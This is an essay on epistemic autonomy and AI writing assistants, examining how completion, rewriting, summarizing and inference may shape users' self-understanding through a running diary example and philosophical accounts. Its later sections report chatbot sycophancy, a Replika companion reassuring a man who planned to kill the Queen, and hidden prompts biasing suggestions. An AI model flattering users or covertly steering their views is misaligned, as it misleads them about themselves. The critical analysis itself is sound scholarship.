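# Epistemic autonomy and AI assistants that finish people's thoughts

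## How assistants complete, rewrite, summarize and infer what people mean

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form, examine and own their beliefs using their own judgment. It comes in degrees, and someone who relies on a doctor or a dictionary for good reason does not lose it. AI assistants, which are programs built on language models, now finish people's sentences, rewrite their drafts and diaries, summarize their writing, and guess at what they want or feel. Philosophers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether this help changes how people understand their own experiences, and when that change is harmful.

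Self-understanding is a person's interpretation of their own feelings, motives, actions and character. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, distinguishes it from self-knowledge, which is factual information about oneself, and from self-narrative, the story a person tells about who they are and are becoming. For example, it is a fact that someone left a dinner at nine o'clock, but why they left and what that shows about them are matters of interpretation. Osler points out that these categories overlap, because the story people tell about themselves also influences which facts they notice. Researchers in human-computer interaction study the subject too, and the review *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) classified 30 of the works it covered under narrative identity.

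### Where people meet these functions

Much of this help is now built into mail programs and phones. In January 2026 Google began giving all Gmail users, starting with English speakers in the United States, a free tool that drafts or polishes emails. The rollout included summaries of long threads and one-click replies that imitate the user's style. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* also describes an inbox, at first for testers only, that ranks correspondents partly by the relationships it infers from message content. The drafting tool analyzes past emails for greetings, sign-offs and, in Google's words quoted by Fortune (2026), "what's going on in your life".

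In June, Apple (2026) also announced a new Siri that draws on a user's messages, emails and photos. Apple advertises writing with Siri "virtually anywhere you type", and the keyboard prompts people to use it when they edit text, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27* (2026) reports that suggested replies to incoming messages now follow the user's writing style. Chatbots such as ChatGPT carry information from one conversation into later ones, so a remark about a difficult sister in March can affect an answer in June.

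### How a model continues a sentence

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's answers are close to random. Training on millions of sentences adjusts the model's internal numbers until "right", "around" and "back" get high probabilities and most other words get very low ones. To write, the program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The pick involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

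Developers call this first phase pre-training, and its product a base model. A chatbot also replies by continuing text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that the program lays out the conversation as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model continues the assistant's part. The earlier text changes which continuations are most probable. The model therefore uses the same process to rewrite a diary entry, or to say what it reveals about its author, as it does to suggest words at the cursor.

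Post-training, in which developers adjust the base model to produce the kind of answer they want, also changes the probabilities. A common method, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), rewards outputs that match human preferences and penalizes those that do not. This makes models more useful, but it also seems to make their writing more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured this effect by scoring surprise as the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of 30% scores 1.2, and one with a probability of 2% scores 3.9. Two families of small open models wrote very short stories at each stage of training, and a base model from the other family was used to score them. For one family, Zephyr, average surprise per token fell from 2.105 to 1.581 after the first stage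 of post-training, equivalent to the typical probability of each token rising from about 12% to about 21%. For the other, OLMo-2, it fell by only 7 to 9 percent, so the size of the effect varies, and neither figure should be assumed to apply to a phone keyboard. Human raters may be part of the cause. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work which found that people's recorded preferences favor familiar text, a tendency known as typicality bias.

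The other influence is instructions the user does not see. A company can place a system message, a set of standing directions, ahead of everything the user types. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that developers and users can steer a model's tone, depth, format and even point of view within safety limits. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose, though that promise covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT. In *Reactive Writers*, a co-writing experiment, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) made a model's suggestions to writers favor one side on whether social media is good for society, just by prompting it to take that side.

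Suppose a woman writing in her diary has typed "I left the dinner early because I felt" and stopped. At the dinner, her friend Ruth had announced a new job. If the woman kept looking for the right word, she would arrive at "envious". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Next word | Base model | After post-training | With a hidden instruction to be warm and encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
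| tired | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| overwhelmed | 16% | 30% | 45% |
| sick | 16% | 12% | 9% |
| awkward | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| bored | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| envious | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| all other words | 12% | 4.5% | 4.8% |

The base model would suggest "envious" about once in fifty times. After post-training that would fall to once in two hundred, and with the hidden instruction to once in five hundred. In practice the word might never come up, because programs often discard the least likely words before picking. A common setting, which Nik Khah and Bahreini also used, keeps only the most likely words that together make up 95% of the probability. In the last two columns the top five words already reach 95%, so "envious" is discarded. The effect also compounds, because each word the program picks becomes part of the text it continues. If it picks "overwhelmed", then "by the noise" is a natural continuation,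 and this gives the entry a cause that the diarist never mentioned.

This can happen simply because most people who leave dinners early write that they were tired, even if nobody at the company has anything against envy. But the displacement is not inevitable. If the diary had already contained the sentence "Ruth got the job I applied for", the probability of "envious" would presumably have been much higher, and a diarist about to settle for "bad" might have found a better word on the screen.

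### Four operations on one diary entry

In **completion**, the case just described, the assistant offers text that continues what the user is writing. The user sees a few words at the cursor, but not the alternatives, their probabilities, or any instruction that shaped the ranking. The timing probably matters most. In the tool that Bhat and colleagues studied, suggestions appeared when the writer paused, typically for two seconds, and someone trying to name a feeling can easily pause for longer. The diarist can ignore "overwhelmed", but only after she has read it. Writers in the study often turned to the suggestion before they had finished working out their own ideas, yet they felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

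**Rewriting** happens once there is a draft. Suppose the diarist wrote, without help, "I left the dinner early because I felt envious of Ruth's new job." She asks for a smoother version and gets, "I left dinner early because I was feeling a bit envious of Ruth's new job." The grammar was already fine, but the added "a bit" makes her envy sound milder, and she can catch this only if she compares the two versions. The assistant usually doesn't give a reason for each change.

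Some rewriting goes further and reframes events, giving them a different interpretation. The diarist might get back, "I left the dinner early to look after myself, and Ruth's news reminded me how much I want to grow." She still left, and Ruth still has the job, but the envy has become ambition. Therapists do something similar on purpose. Their technique, cognitive reframing, turns harmful thoughts into more constructive ones and has a good clinical record. Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, built a tool that automates it. Out of the writer's sight, a chain of prompts has the model identify her thoughts, emotions and "cognitive distortions" (unfair or exaggerated patterns of thinking), challenge them, recast them in more balanced terms, and tie the result to her values. The writer sees the new story in a text box. Yang and colleagues note that in tools of this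 kind the therapeutic framework is fixed in advance and may not be visible to the user. They also argue that when software edits a private account of a painful event, rather than a message to somebody else, it may change how the writer understands herself as well as how she presents herself. Mental health platforms have already offered such tools to hundreds of thousands of people.

**Summarizing** works by leaving things out. Suppose the diarist asks in December for a one-paragraph summary of her year, and one line reads, "You often left social events early because you were tired." Seven entries mention leaving early. Five blame tiredness, one blames something she ate, and one says "envious". The line is a fair summary, but it omits the entry she might have learned most from. She can't tell without rereading the diary, which is the work she was trying to avoid, and after several months she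 remembers less of the evening to check the summary against. In email the delay can be much shorter. Gmail shows its summary when the user opens a long thread, before they have read the replies. Osler describes a similar effect with pictures. A phone that sets years of family Christmas photos to sentimental music makes the family seem loving, whatever the photos leave out. Audits of current models' output have tried to measure how often their summaries and edits alter meaning.

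**Inferring** is guessing what a user wants, means or feels beyond what the user has said, and it can be done from very little text. Suppose the diarist tells a chatbot only that she left the dinner early. Drawing on her stored complaints about crowded restaurants, the chatbot replies that she must have been overwhelmed again and offers to draft an apology to the host. The reply is sympathetic and the offer is useful, but she does not see which old conversations the guess rests on or how weak it is. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the Model Spec that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use". Inference can come earliest of the four operations, before the person has tried to put the experience into words, and some assistants offer such guesses without being asked.

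Real products combine these operations. In Google's own example of a suggested reply, an aunt asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. The software completes the exchange by drafting an answer in the user's style, which requires inferring what the user would like to say. That inference hardly matters when the question is about cake, but the same feature also works on a message that asks "Are you upset with me?", where it matters more.

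### From a changed text to diminished autonomy

Going from "the assistant changed her words" to "the assistant changed her mind", and from there to a loss of autonomy, involves at least four separate claims. The diary shows how different they are.

1. **The text changed.** The entry has "overwhelmed" where the diarist would have written "envious". She may know perfectly well that it is shorthand.
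2. **A belief changed.** She now thinks that the restaurant was unbearably loud.
3. **Her self-understanding changed.** She comes to see herself as a person who cannot cope with crowds, and reads other evenings in that light.
4. **Her autonomy was diminished.** She has become less able to form, examine and own her view of what happened.

Evidence that an assistant changes what people write is not evidence that it changes what they believe, and evidence of changed beliefs is not evidence that people see themselves differently. According to company data that Fortune reported, 70% of the business customers who used Google's drafting tool in Gmail or Docs took its suggestion. That shows that a lot of text changed, but not what the senders believed afterwards. Beliefs can also change without the assistant's words entering the writing. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change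 how you write* reported on an experiment in which biased suggestions shifted people's stated attitudes on political and social issues, even among people who used none of the suggested text. But the questions concerned issues such as the death penalty, and people can change their minds about those without seeing themselves any differently.

The step to autonomy is the hardest because it depends on how the change came about and who is using the tool. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, imagine Agnes, who uses the writing aid Grammarly at nine years old and again as a professional editor. She has minimal autonomy in using it as a child but keeps a high degree of autonomy as an editor, because she is then competent to judge its suggestions. The same correction could appear on her screen both times. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence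 on someone's thinking harmful, but most would want to know more than whether the thinking changed. Suppose the chatbot had asked the diarist whether Ruth's news had anything to do with her leaving, and after an uncomfortable minute she had decided that it did. Her text, her belief and her understanding of herself would all have changed because of the assistant, but she would have had good reason to call the conclusion her own.

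## Philosophical accounts of how wording an experience shapes it

When a chatbot's question leads the diarist to decide that she left the dinner because she envied Ruth, she may have recognized an envy she had felt all evening. Or she may have felt only a tight stomach and a wish to be elsewhere, which became envy once she thought of it that way. Philosophers disagree about which case is usual, and the answer matters to anyone who lets an assistant supply the word. If she already felt envy and the assistant suggests "overwhelmed", the suggestion is wrong, and she can correct it when she notices. If the word helps to make the feeling what it is, accepting a wrong suggestion may leave her with nothing to check it against.

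### Finding out what one feels

The most natural view of self-knowledge is that feelings and motives already exist before people discover them through introspection. This fits much of people's experience. They struggle to be honest with themselves, and sometimes they learn years later that they were in love, or angry with a parent. None of that would make sense if believing something about oneself made it true.

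On the detective view, people have first-person authority (the special standing to say what they themselves think, feel or intend) because they are best placed to observe their own minds. But someone else might be better placed. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong, who thought of introspection as a kind of inner perception, accepted that one person could in principle have introspective access to another's mind. An assistant could do better than the person even without such access. If it has a year of diary entries, and the diarist has forgotten most of them, its guess about why she usually leaves early may well be better than hers. A consistent defender of the detective view should then want her to take that guess seriously.

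People already defer like this about their bodies. Osler observes that someone who mentions being a bad sleeper is likely to be asked how many hours their Fitbit, a wrist-worn tracker, has recorded. That seems reasonable for sleep. But people start to treat whatever a device can easily count as if it were what they wanted to know, as when they judge their health by a step count, and motives are much harder to count than steps.

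### Making up one's mind

The philosopher Richard Moran thinks the detective picture leaves out the person's own part in having a mind. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, a short summary of his book on self-knowledge, Moran (2004) distinguishes theoretical questions about oneself from deliberative ones. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering a feeling that already exists. They answer a deliberative question, such as "What do I think about the chances of getting there on time?", by thinking about the traffic and coming to a view.

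If someone asks the diarist whether she believes Ruth will be good at the new job, she will think about Ruth rather than search her mind for a belief. In general, a person can answer "Do I believe that P?" by answering "Is P true?" Philosophers call this feature transparency, and Moran calls an answer reached this way an avowal. Transparency explains why people can usually say what they believe without gathering evidence about themselves. Avowal gives first-person authority a different basis, because someone who avows a belief takes responsibility for it, and nobody else can do that for them.

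Some feelings work in a similar way. Envying Ruth, for example, involves seeing her job as worth having. "I don't know how I feel about Ruth's news" could mean that the diarist has a feeling she can't identify, or that she hasn't settled how to take the news. If she hasn't settled it, she needs to think more about the job, and whether she would really have wanted it, than about herself.

This does not always work. A man may be sure that flying is safe and still be terrified on every flight. Moran grants that transparency is not a law of logic, and that people must sometimes study their own attitudes as they would a stranger's. His critics reply that he still treats attitudes as too intellectual, since much of what people feel arises without anything like deliberation. Their objection seems right about the diarist's first few minutes at the table, but less so about the hour she later spends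 writing.

If Moran is right, an assistant can help her identify a feeling but cannot make up her mind for her, however good its data. Suppose it infers from her records that she is envious, and she accepts this because the records are good. She then knows about her envy in the way she knows her blood type. A reminder that Ruth had asked for her advice before applying would help in a different way, by giving her something to think about. So an assistant that asks about the dinner leaves more of the thinking to her than one that finishes a sentence beginning "I felt".

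### Descriptions that change what they describe

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people who acquire a richer vocabulary of emotion come to have richer emotional lives, as well as better descriptions of them. He rejects the view that this vocabulary merely labels feelings people would have anyway. A powerful novel, for example, can give a reader a picture of an emotion they had never been aware of, and there is no neat line between learning to identify that emotion and becoming able to feel it.

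The other simple account is that thinking of an experience in a certain way makes it so. Taylor rejects this too, because people cannot force just any new definition on themselves, and others can fairly judge some of the definitions they gladly adopt to be inauthentic or wrong-headed. His own position lies between the two. He describes human beings as "self-interpreting" animals, whose understanding of their situation partly determines what it means to them. So when a woman becomes clear about her envy, she learns something and is also changed by it.

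Moran accepts that describing a feeling can change it, but he thinks this depends on the person making up her mind, not on the description alone. A description given as a joke or an exercise, which nobody believes, changes nothing. If a diarist types "I was overjoyed for Ruth" to see how it looks, she does not become overjoyed. A feeling changes when the person comes to believe something new about it. Someone who concludes that their guilt was baseless will usually stop feeling guilty, and may feel relieved or embarrassed instead.

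A new description can also change a person's state without becoming true. Suppose two diarists both envy Ruth, but one thinks her envy is shameful while the other takes it as a hint about her career. The first will avoid Ruth and the second may ask her for advice, so an account of their feelings would be poor if it left out how they see them. This holds even if one of them is mistaken, because her mistake is now part of how she feels about Ruth.

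A few descriptions make themselves true, and they tend to be unwelcome. A husband who comes to believe that he has mixed feelings about his marriage has, to that extent, mixed feelings. He can't make himself wholehearted by believing that he is, because being wholehearted means having no such doubts. Similarly, if a chatbot suggests to the diarist that she might be ambivalent about Ruth, the suggestion could turn out to be right just because she took it seriously. Assuring her that she is purely happy for Ruth can't make it true in this way. People usually worry about flattery from chatbots, but a gentle, probing question can also create some of the ambivalence it seems to find, though that ambivalence may be as shallow as a passing thought.

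Taylor's view also gives a reason to care about the range of words an assistant suggests. If people's feelings depend partly on the distinctions they can draw, a diarist who is offered the same few words for discomfort every evening might eventually distinguish fewer kinds of discomfort. This is conjecture, and the assistant could also have the opposite effect. She could ask it how envy differs from jealousy and, with a good answer, notice the difference for the first time.

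### What happens when people put feelings and preferences into words

*What language does to feelings* (Colombetti, 2009) distinguishes several relations between words and feelings. Language can report a feeling, but it can also help to constitute it, clarify it, strengthen it, or bring on a new and often surprising one. When the diarist writes "envious", she might be reporting what she already knew at the table, turning a vague unease into something definite, making a small envy larger by dwelling on it, or causing a shame she hadn't felt until she saw the word. All of these could happen in one entry. Colombetti adds that shared labels make complex feelings visible and easy to reach, so the words in public use affect private experience too.

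Naming a feeling can also calm it, an effect psychologists call affect labelling. Jarrett (2019) reports in *Emotions are calmed by putting them into words* that many laboratory studies have found this effect, although people tend to expect the opposite. In a test outside the laboratory, Rui Fan and colleagues searched over a billion tweets for moments when people named their emotional state, then compared the emotional language before and after. If naming itself brings some relief, the diarist should be careful about taking her relief as a sign that "overwhelmed" was the right name.

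The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues tested whether putting a preference into words can change it, which is closer to the philosophers' question. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), they showed students five posters, two of them reproductions of paintings by Monet and van Gogh and three of them humorous. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about an unrelated subject. All the students then rated the posters and chose one to take home.

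Among the students who had analyzed their reasons, 36% chose a humorous poster, compared with 5% of those who had not. When the researchers telephoned about three weeks later, the students who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

Wilson and his colleagues attributed the result to some reasons being easier to put into words than others. Someone without training can easily explain why a caption is funny but struggles to explain why a Monet is pleasing. The students wrote down reasons that came readily and sounded plausible, took these to be their real reasons, and adjusted their preference to match. Over the following weeks, they seem to have returned to their original preference and felt some regret. *Thinking Too Much* (1991), an earlier paper by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, reported a similar result with strawberry jam. The ratings of students who simply tasted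 five jams correlated with those of expert tasters at about 0.55, compared with about 0.11 for students who first analyzed their reasons.

In the poster experiment, wording changed what the students preferred, as Taylor would expect, and they acted on the change. But their regret suggests that an earlier preference had survived the rewording, which is what a detective would look for. The result is harder to reconcile with Moran's account. The students did what he recommends by thinking about the posters rather than themselves, yet they seem to have ended up knowing their own taste less well. A defender of Moran could reply that they deliberated badly, using whatever considerations were easiest to write down.

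The experiment had only about forty students, and a poster matters much less to most people than a friendship. The students also had to find their own words, and it is hard to predict how an assistant would change the situation. It could help a student say what is good about the Monet, which might protect the original preference. It could also offer the most common reasons for liking posters, which are roughly the reasons the students gave without help.

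### The story a word goes into

Some philosophers think the life story matters more than any single word in it. Marya Schechtman argues that people make themselves the persons they are by understanding their lives as continuing stories. On her view, most of the story can stay implicit, but a person must be able to tell the relevant part when asked, and it must fit the basic facts. Catriona Mackenzie stresses integration, which means fitting one's past, emotions, bodily experience and values into a point of view from which one can act. Peter Goldie thought that narrative matters a great deal to how people think about their past but is not what a self consists of. He also warned that people tend to give their lives the tidy plots and endings of fiction. Galen Strawson rejects the narrative approach. He reports that he has no sense of his life as a story and does not think he is worse off for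 it.

For people who do think in stories, where a word is later used matters more than how accurate it was on the night. "Overwhelmed" matters little in one entry, but the December summary turns tiredness into a character trait, which the diarist may then use to explain unrelated evenings. Goldie's warning applies most directly to the rewritten entry in which Ruth's news became a reminder to grow, because a good ending is no evidence that anything like it happened.

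Osler reports the philosopher Anna Bortolan's suggestion that digital records can support people's sense of who they are during depression. For example, a mood tracker that shows earlier low periods passing after a few weeks could help someone believe that the current one will pass too. Osler also imagines the reverse, in which a person with years of digital records of depression finds it hard to start a new story about themselves as content.

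### When another person takes over the story

People rarely work out these stories alone. In *Narrative gaslighting*, Fabry (2025) points out that much self-narration happens in ordinary conversation, where listeners ask questions, add details, agree, object and frown. She argues that, until recently, philosophers wrote almost entirely about listeners who help.

Eleanor Byrne describes the most dependent form of this joint storytelling, narrative deference, in which a person gives someone else authority over the account of an experience central to their own life story. One of her examples is a woman with seizures who often loses awareness shortly before they begin. The woman relies on her partner to tell her how she was behaving and to make sense of what she was feeling, and this affects what she tells her psychiatrist. Asking a friend what time dinner started would not count, because the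 answer doesn't matter to a person's sense of who they are.

Deferring in this way can be sensible. *Narrative deference* (Byrne, 2024) lists some possible benefits for an ill person. Deferring to parents may preserve a coherent or desirable story, deferring to a doctor may make sense of an overwhelming situation, and deferring to a partner may prevent a quarrel with the person who provides the care. But an account can bring these benefits without being accurate. A mother may sincerely explain her grown son's temper by his father's bad influence, and he may accept the explanation because it is the only one he has, when another would have served him better. Deference also does not require much trust in the other person. Someone only has to trust their own version less, so deference can continue in relationships full of suspicion.

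Gaslighting undermines this trust in oneself. Fabry describes three ways to gaslight someone who is trying to tell their own story. The gaslighter may cast doubt on the victim's memory ("Are you sure this really happened?"). He may accept the remembered events but treat the victim as incapable of making sense of them. Or he may deny that she is competent to use the concept she needs, such as sexual harassment. These tactics often occur together. Over time the victim loses confidence in her ability to remember, interpret and name what happened to her.

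### Osler's two worries about chatbots

Osler applies both ideas to software. Her example of gaslighting is again the phone with the sentimental family photos, but its user has lived through an abusive relationship and begins to doubt their own darker memories. This stretches the concept, because Fabry's gaslighter acts with malice and a phone has none. The user's loss of confidence could still be just as real, and they would have nobody to accuse.

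Osler worries that people will defer to chatbots' interpretations of their experiences. Many people respond to a chatbot as if it were another person but also trust it as an impartial machine, so its interpretations can seem as intimate as a friend's opinion and as credible as a measurement. Osler imagines telling the chatbot Claude about a difficult day at work and reading in its reply that she was brave to have an uncomfortable conversation, though she might never have thought of it as bravery.

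A chatbot was not at the office or the dinner, so it usually can't supply missing events as the partner in Byrne's example does, but it can take over interpreting what happened. Osler worries that its interpretations will often be the conventional ones, because models learn from text full of social prejudice, and that people who trust the machine to be neutral will be slow to notice. People whose experiences the dominant culture already describes badly would have the most to lose.

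Osler also has the opposite worry, that chatbots give people too much control over their own stories. Users decide what to disclose and how to word it, and can rephrase until they like the answer. Chatbots also tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Osler remarks that her sister would confirm that she is a bossy older sister, and might raise an eyebrow if she claimed to be a quiet one. A chatbot with only her own messages to go on would have little basis for disputing that claim.

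Her most serious example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor in 2021 after he set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his companion on the chatbot app Replika had reassured him of his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed him with psychosis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a less extreme version of the pattern, in which chatbots commonly rephrased and extended what users had said and told them it had grand implications.

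The two worries, that a person surrenders her story and that she dictates it, can both hold if she doesn't realize how much of the answer came from her question. Suppose the diarist tells the chatbot that the restaurant was loud and that she left to protect her energy, but does not mention Ruth. The chatbot agrees that she was overwhelmed and praises her for setting a boundary. She treats this reply as a second opinion, although she chose every fact it was based on. Osler describes this as an illusion of confirmation by someone else.

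Osler argues from examples, so she cannot show how often any of this happens. She also calls the sycophancy "programmed", which makes it sound more fixed than it is. It seems to come largely from training on human approval, so developers can reduce it, and some users ask for criticism and get it. She does expect chatbots to help some people, particularly those who are lonely or have something they would be embarrassed to tell another person.

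### The friend who finds the right word

Suppose a friend who was at the table tells the diarist the next day, "I think you were a bit envious of Ruth", and after a pause she agrees. Hardly anyone would conclude that she had lost some of her self-authorship, which means deciding for herself what she thinks and values and how to interpret her life. People get words for their feelings from friends, therapists, editors, novels and songs. If a thought stopped being one's own when somebody else supplied the word for it, almost nobody would have any thoughts of their own. This seems to refute the simple claim that an assistant's words are alien because they came from an assistant.

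The friend and the assistant may still be doing different things. The friend saw the diarist's face when Ruth made her announcement, so the word she suggests reflects evidence the diarist did not give her. Her agreement is also worth having partly because she might have said something unwelcome. A therapist was not at the dinner, but a good one hears the hesitation before an answer, treats the suggested word as a proposal, and can come back to it next week. An editor works on an existing draft, whereas an assistant can offer a completion before there is a draft.

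Most of these differences depend on how the assistant works and who the friend is. A developer could make the assistant wait for a full draft, offer several conflicting words, or ask the diarist what happened just before she wanted to leave. Friends can also be much worse than software. A friend may flatter the diarist or enjoy thinking that she is the envious one. Gaslighters are usually partners, relatives, friends or colleagues, because that kind of damage requires closeness.

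The effects of scale are harder to prevent through design. When a friend suggests an odd word, it affects one diary, and other people's friends will suggest different words. A widely used assistant can suggest "overwhelmed" to many people on the same night. If Colombetti is right about shared labels, that could change which feelings everyone finds easy to recognize. It is unclear whether this influence is harmful, since popular novels and psychology books have long done something similar.

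### What makes "yes, that is what I meant" true

When someone offers a word that seems to fit, the person often feels a brief sense of recognition, but that feeling is weak evidence that the word is right. Osler draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that the pleasant "a-ha" feeling of understanding encourages people to stop inquiring, and that they can have it without understanding. The diarist could feel the same recognition when offered "envious" one evening and "overwhelmed" on another.

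When she agrees with the chatbot that she feels envy, she has discovered something if the word fits things that were true before the chatbot suggested it. Perhaps she had looked up the salary on her way home, or noticed that she was the only one at the table who hadn't congratulated Ruth. The best evidence is anything the chatbot didn't use to make its suggestion. If it guessed envy because she had told it about the salary, the salary can't also confirm the guess.

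Calling herself "envious" is a decision if her feelings were unsettled and more than one word would have described them fairly. She might have felt some envy, some tiredness and some worry about her own career, with nothing to make one of these the real feeling. By saying "envious", she picks one and commits to it, and she may then owe Ruth a warmer message. People often settle what they feel in this way without faking anything, and the decision is hers if she has thought about Ruth and the job and is prepared to stand by it.

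Accepting the word is a mistake if it conflicts with what happened, or if she agreed only because it was fluent, kind or first. One rough check is whether she would have agreed just as readily to a different word. If "tired", "overwhelmed" and "envious" would all have felt equally right, her agreement is very little evidence about the dinner. She could also have accepted any of them because her feeling was still unsettled, so it then matters whether she goes on to make up her mind or just lets the word stand.

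The tense of the sentence also matters. How the diarist feels about Ruth now is partly up to her and can change as she thinks it over, but she can't change why she left the restaurant last night. "That is what I meant" is also in the past tense, so a person who has just made up her mind can easily think she is remembering. She may be right about how she feels today but wrong about when she started to feel that way.

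A mistaken description can also become accurate later. If she accepts "overwhelmed", turns down the next two invitations because of it, and then finds a party unbearable after a month at home, the word will by then describe her quite well, although it will still be wrong about how she felt at the dinner.

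## Philosophical accounts of when influence on thinking is a harm

People get most of their words for feelings from others, so an influence on the diarist's thinking can't be harmful just because it came from outside, or because she would have thought something different without it. Anyone who objects to the assistant suggesting "overwhelmed" but not to the friend suggesting "envious" has to explain why only the first is harmful.

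Philosophers usually describe the harm in terms of autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that most accounts of autonomy require both competence and authenticity. A person is competent if she can reason, control herself and avoid systematic self-deception, and her values and desires are authentic if they are in some sense her own. Most adults meet the minimum standard for autonomy, and accepting a suggested word in a diary doesn't change that. But a person can also lack autonomy in one area, like a smoker who can't quit but otherwise runs his life well. Philosophers have proposed at least four tests that apply to a single belief, such as the diarist's belief about why she left.

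### Would she accept the belief on reflection?

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin hold that a desire is a person's own when she endorses it on reflection. Frankfurt compares two addicts who both take a drug. One hates his craving and the other is glad of it, and only the second acts on a desire he has made his own. If we apply this test to beliefs, "overwhelmed" would be the diarist's own view if she thought it over and still accepted it. The test respects her first-person authority, and she can apply it without knowing anything about language models.

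However, the same influence may have shaped her reflection. If a chatbot has been telling her for a year that crowds drain her, she will judge the word "overwhelmed" using ideas that came from the chatbot. She could examine those ideas too, but only by using other ideas, and it is not obvious where the checking should stop. Dworkin later dropped the requirement that a person endorse what moves her. He instead required, among other things, that she be able to ask whether she identifies with it.

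Carter (2020), in *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, gives a sharper counterexample. Ann and Beth both believe that Cicero's scribe was named Tiro. Ann read it in a book. Scientists brainwashed Beth until her mind was identical to Ann's on all matters of Roman history. Beth would endorse the belief whenever Ann would, and for the same reasons, yet only Ann seems to know the name. If that is right, what a person thinks now is not enough to settle whether a belief is autonomous. This is a problem for any study that only asks people whether the finished text reflects their views.

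### Would she accept how she came by it?

The philosopher John Christman looks at a belief's history instead. He imagines a woman who discovers that someone abused her as a child, and who then rejects many of the habits she got from that person. She still loves playing the piano, not remembering that the abuser taught her. Christman thinks her piano playing is not autonomous, because she would feel alienated from it if she knew. On this test, the diarist's belief is her own if she would still accept the word "overwhelmed" after learning, say, that a company had told the model to be warm and encouraging.

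Carter doubts that this works for beliefs. His main example is the philosopher Keith Lehrer's Mr. Truetemp, who doesn't know that a surgeon has put a tiny device in his head that measures the temperature and makes him believe the result. His beliefs are correct, but most philosophers say he doesn't know the temperature. If Truetemp were enthusiastic about merging people with machines, he would be delighted to learn about the device, but his delight would hardly turn the belief into knowledge. Or suppose he believes an expert's forecast and then rejects it because a meteorologist treated him badly when he was a child, even though there was nothing wrong with the belief. On this account, a lover of gadgets and a hater of them could accept the same suggested word in the same way, and only the hater would lose autonomy.

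These objections are strong when the question is about knowledge, Carter's subject, because the temperature is the same whatever Truetemp thinks of machines. They are weaker when the question is about self-authorship, because how the diarist tells the story of her life is partly up to her, and she can reasonably care who helped to write it.

### Did she use her judgment?

Carter's own proposal builds on work by the philosopher Alfred Mele. A belief fails to be autonomous when both of these conditions hold:

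- The person acquired it in a way that bypassed her cognitive competences, or that took effect before she had any.
- As a result, she can't easily enough give it up.

A competence is a disposition to get things right when one is in good shape and well placed to judge. If the surgeons let Truetemp choose his future beliefs while he is drunk, or while he is sober but has no information and flips a coin, he uses his mind but not his competence. A driver who chose to take drugs is responsible for the crash, but Truetemp wouldn't know the temperature just because he had agreed to the operation or paid for the device. Similarly, a user who switches on an assistant may be responsible for what she sends, but that doesn't show that she did the thinking.

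Most single completions pass this test because the user can give them up. The diarist can delete "overwhelmed", and if she examines the word and keeps it, Carter would probably count the belief it expresses as autonomous.

Schwengerer argues in *Partially Autonomous Belief* that bypassing comes in degrees, which seems to fit assistants better. In one experiment Schwengerer cites, people more often judged statements such as "Lima is in Peru" to be true when the text color stood out from the background. In another, they rated rhyming sayings such as "Woes unite foes" as more accurate than versions that didn't rhyme, at least if nobody had warned them about the effect. Ease of reading has no connection with truth, so a belief that rests partly on it partly bypasses the reader's judgment.

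Completions are usually easy to read because the model tends to produce words that commonly come next. A diarist who considers the suggested word "overwhelmed" and agrees with it may be influenced by both her own judgment and how smoothly the sentence reads, and she can't tell how much each contributed.

### Can help from others be part of autonomy?

Relational accounts begin with the fact that nobody learns to think alone. *Socializing Intellectual Autonomy* (Cardiff University, 2020) points out that autonomy seems to conflict with community when people equate governing their own thinking with relying only on themselves. In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (October 2026), Carter and Levy argue that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, tools and technology. On this view, a friend who asks good questions contributes to the diarist's autonomy, because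 being able to talk to her is part of what makes the diarist good at understanding herself.

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy*, the page of a research project that Levy leads, contrasts deferring about facts with deferring about values. It is reasonable to accept an expert's word that vaccines are safe, but much stranger to accept an expert's word that the community matters more than the individual. The diarist's question is somewhere in between. There may be a fact about why she left, but no expert could simply tell her what it should mean to her.

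Some stricter relational theorists hold that a person under someone else's command is not autonomous, even if she freely chose that arrangement. Critics reply that this view reserves autonomy for the kinds of life the theorist approves of. A strict theorist might object to an assistant that users cannot question or do without, even if all its suggestions are good.

### A graded account

Bracker and van Woudenberg combine several of these ideas, beginning with Kant's call to use one's own reason and asking whether people should want to follow it. Extreme epistemic egoists hold that another person's belief is never in itself a reason to share it. Someone who lived by this rule could not know her own date of birth. Weaker egoists would let her rely on others once she had her own evidence that they were reliable. But people have checked very few of the sources they depend on, and most of their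 checks use information that came from somebody else. Bracker and van Woudenberg reject both forms of egoism.

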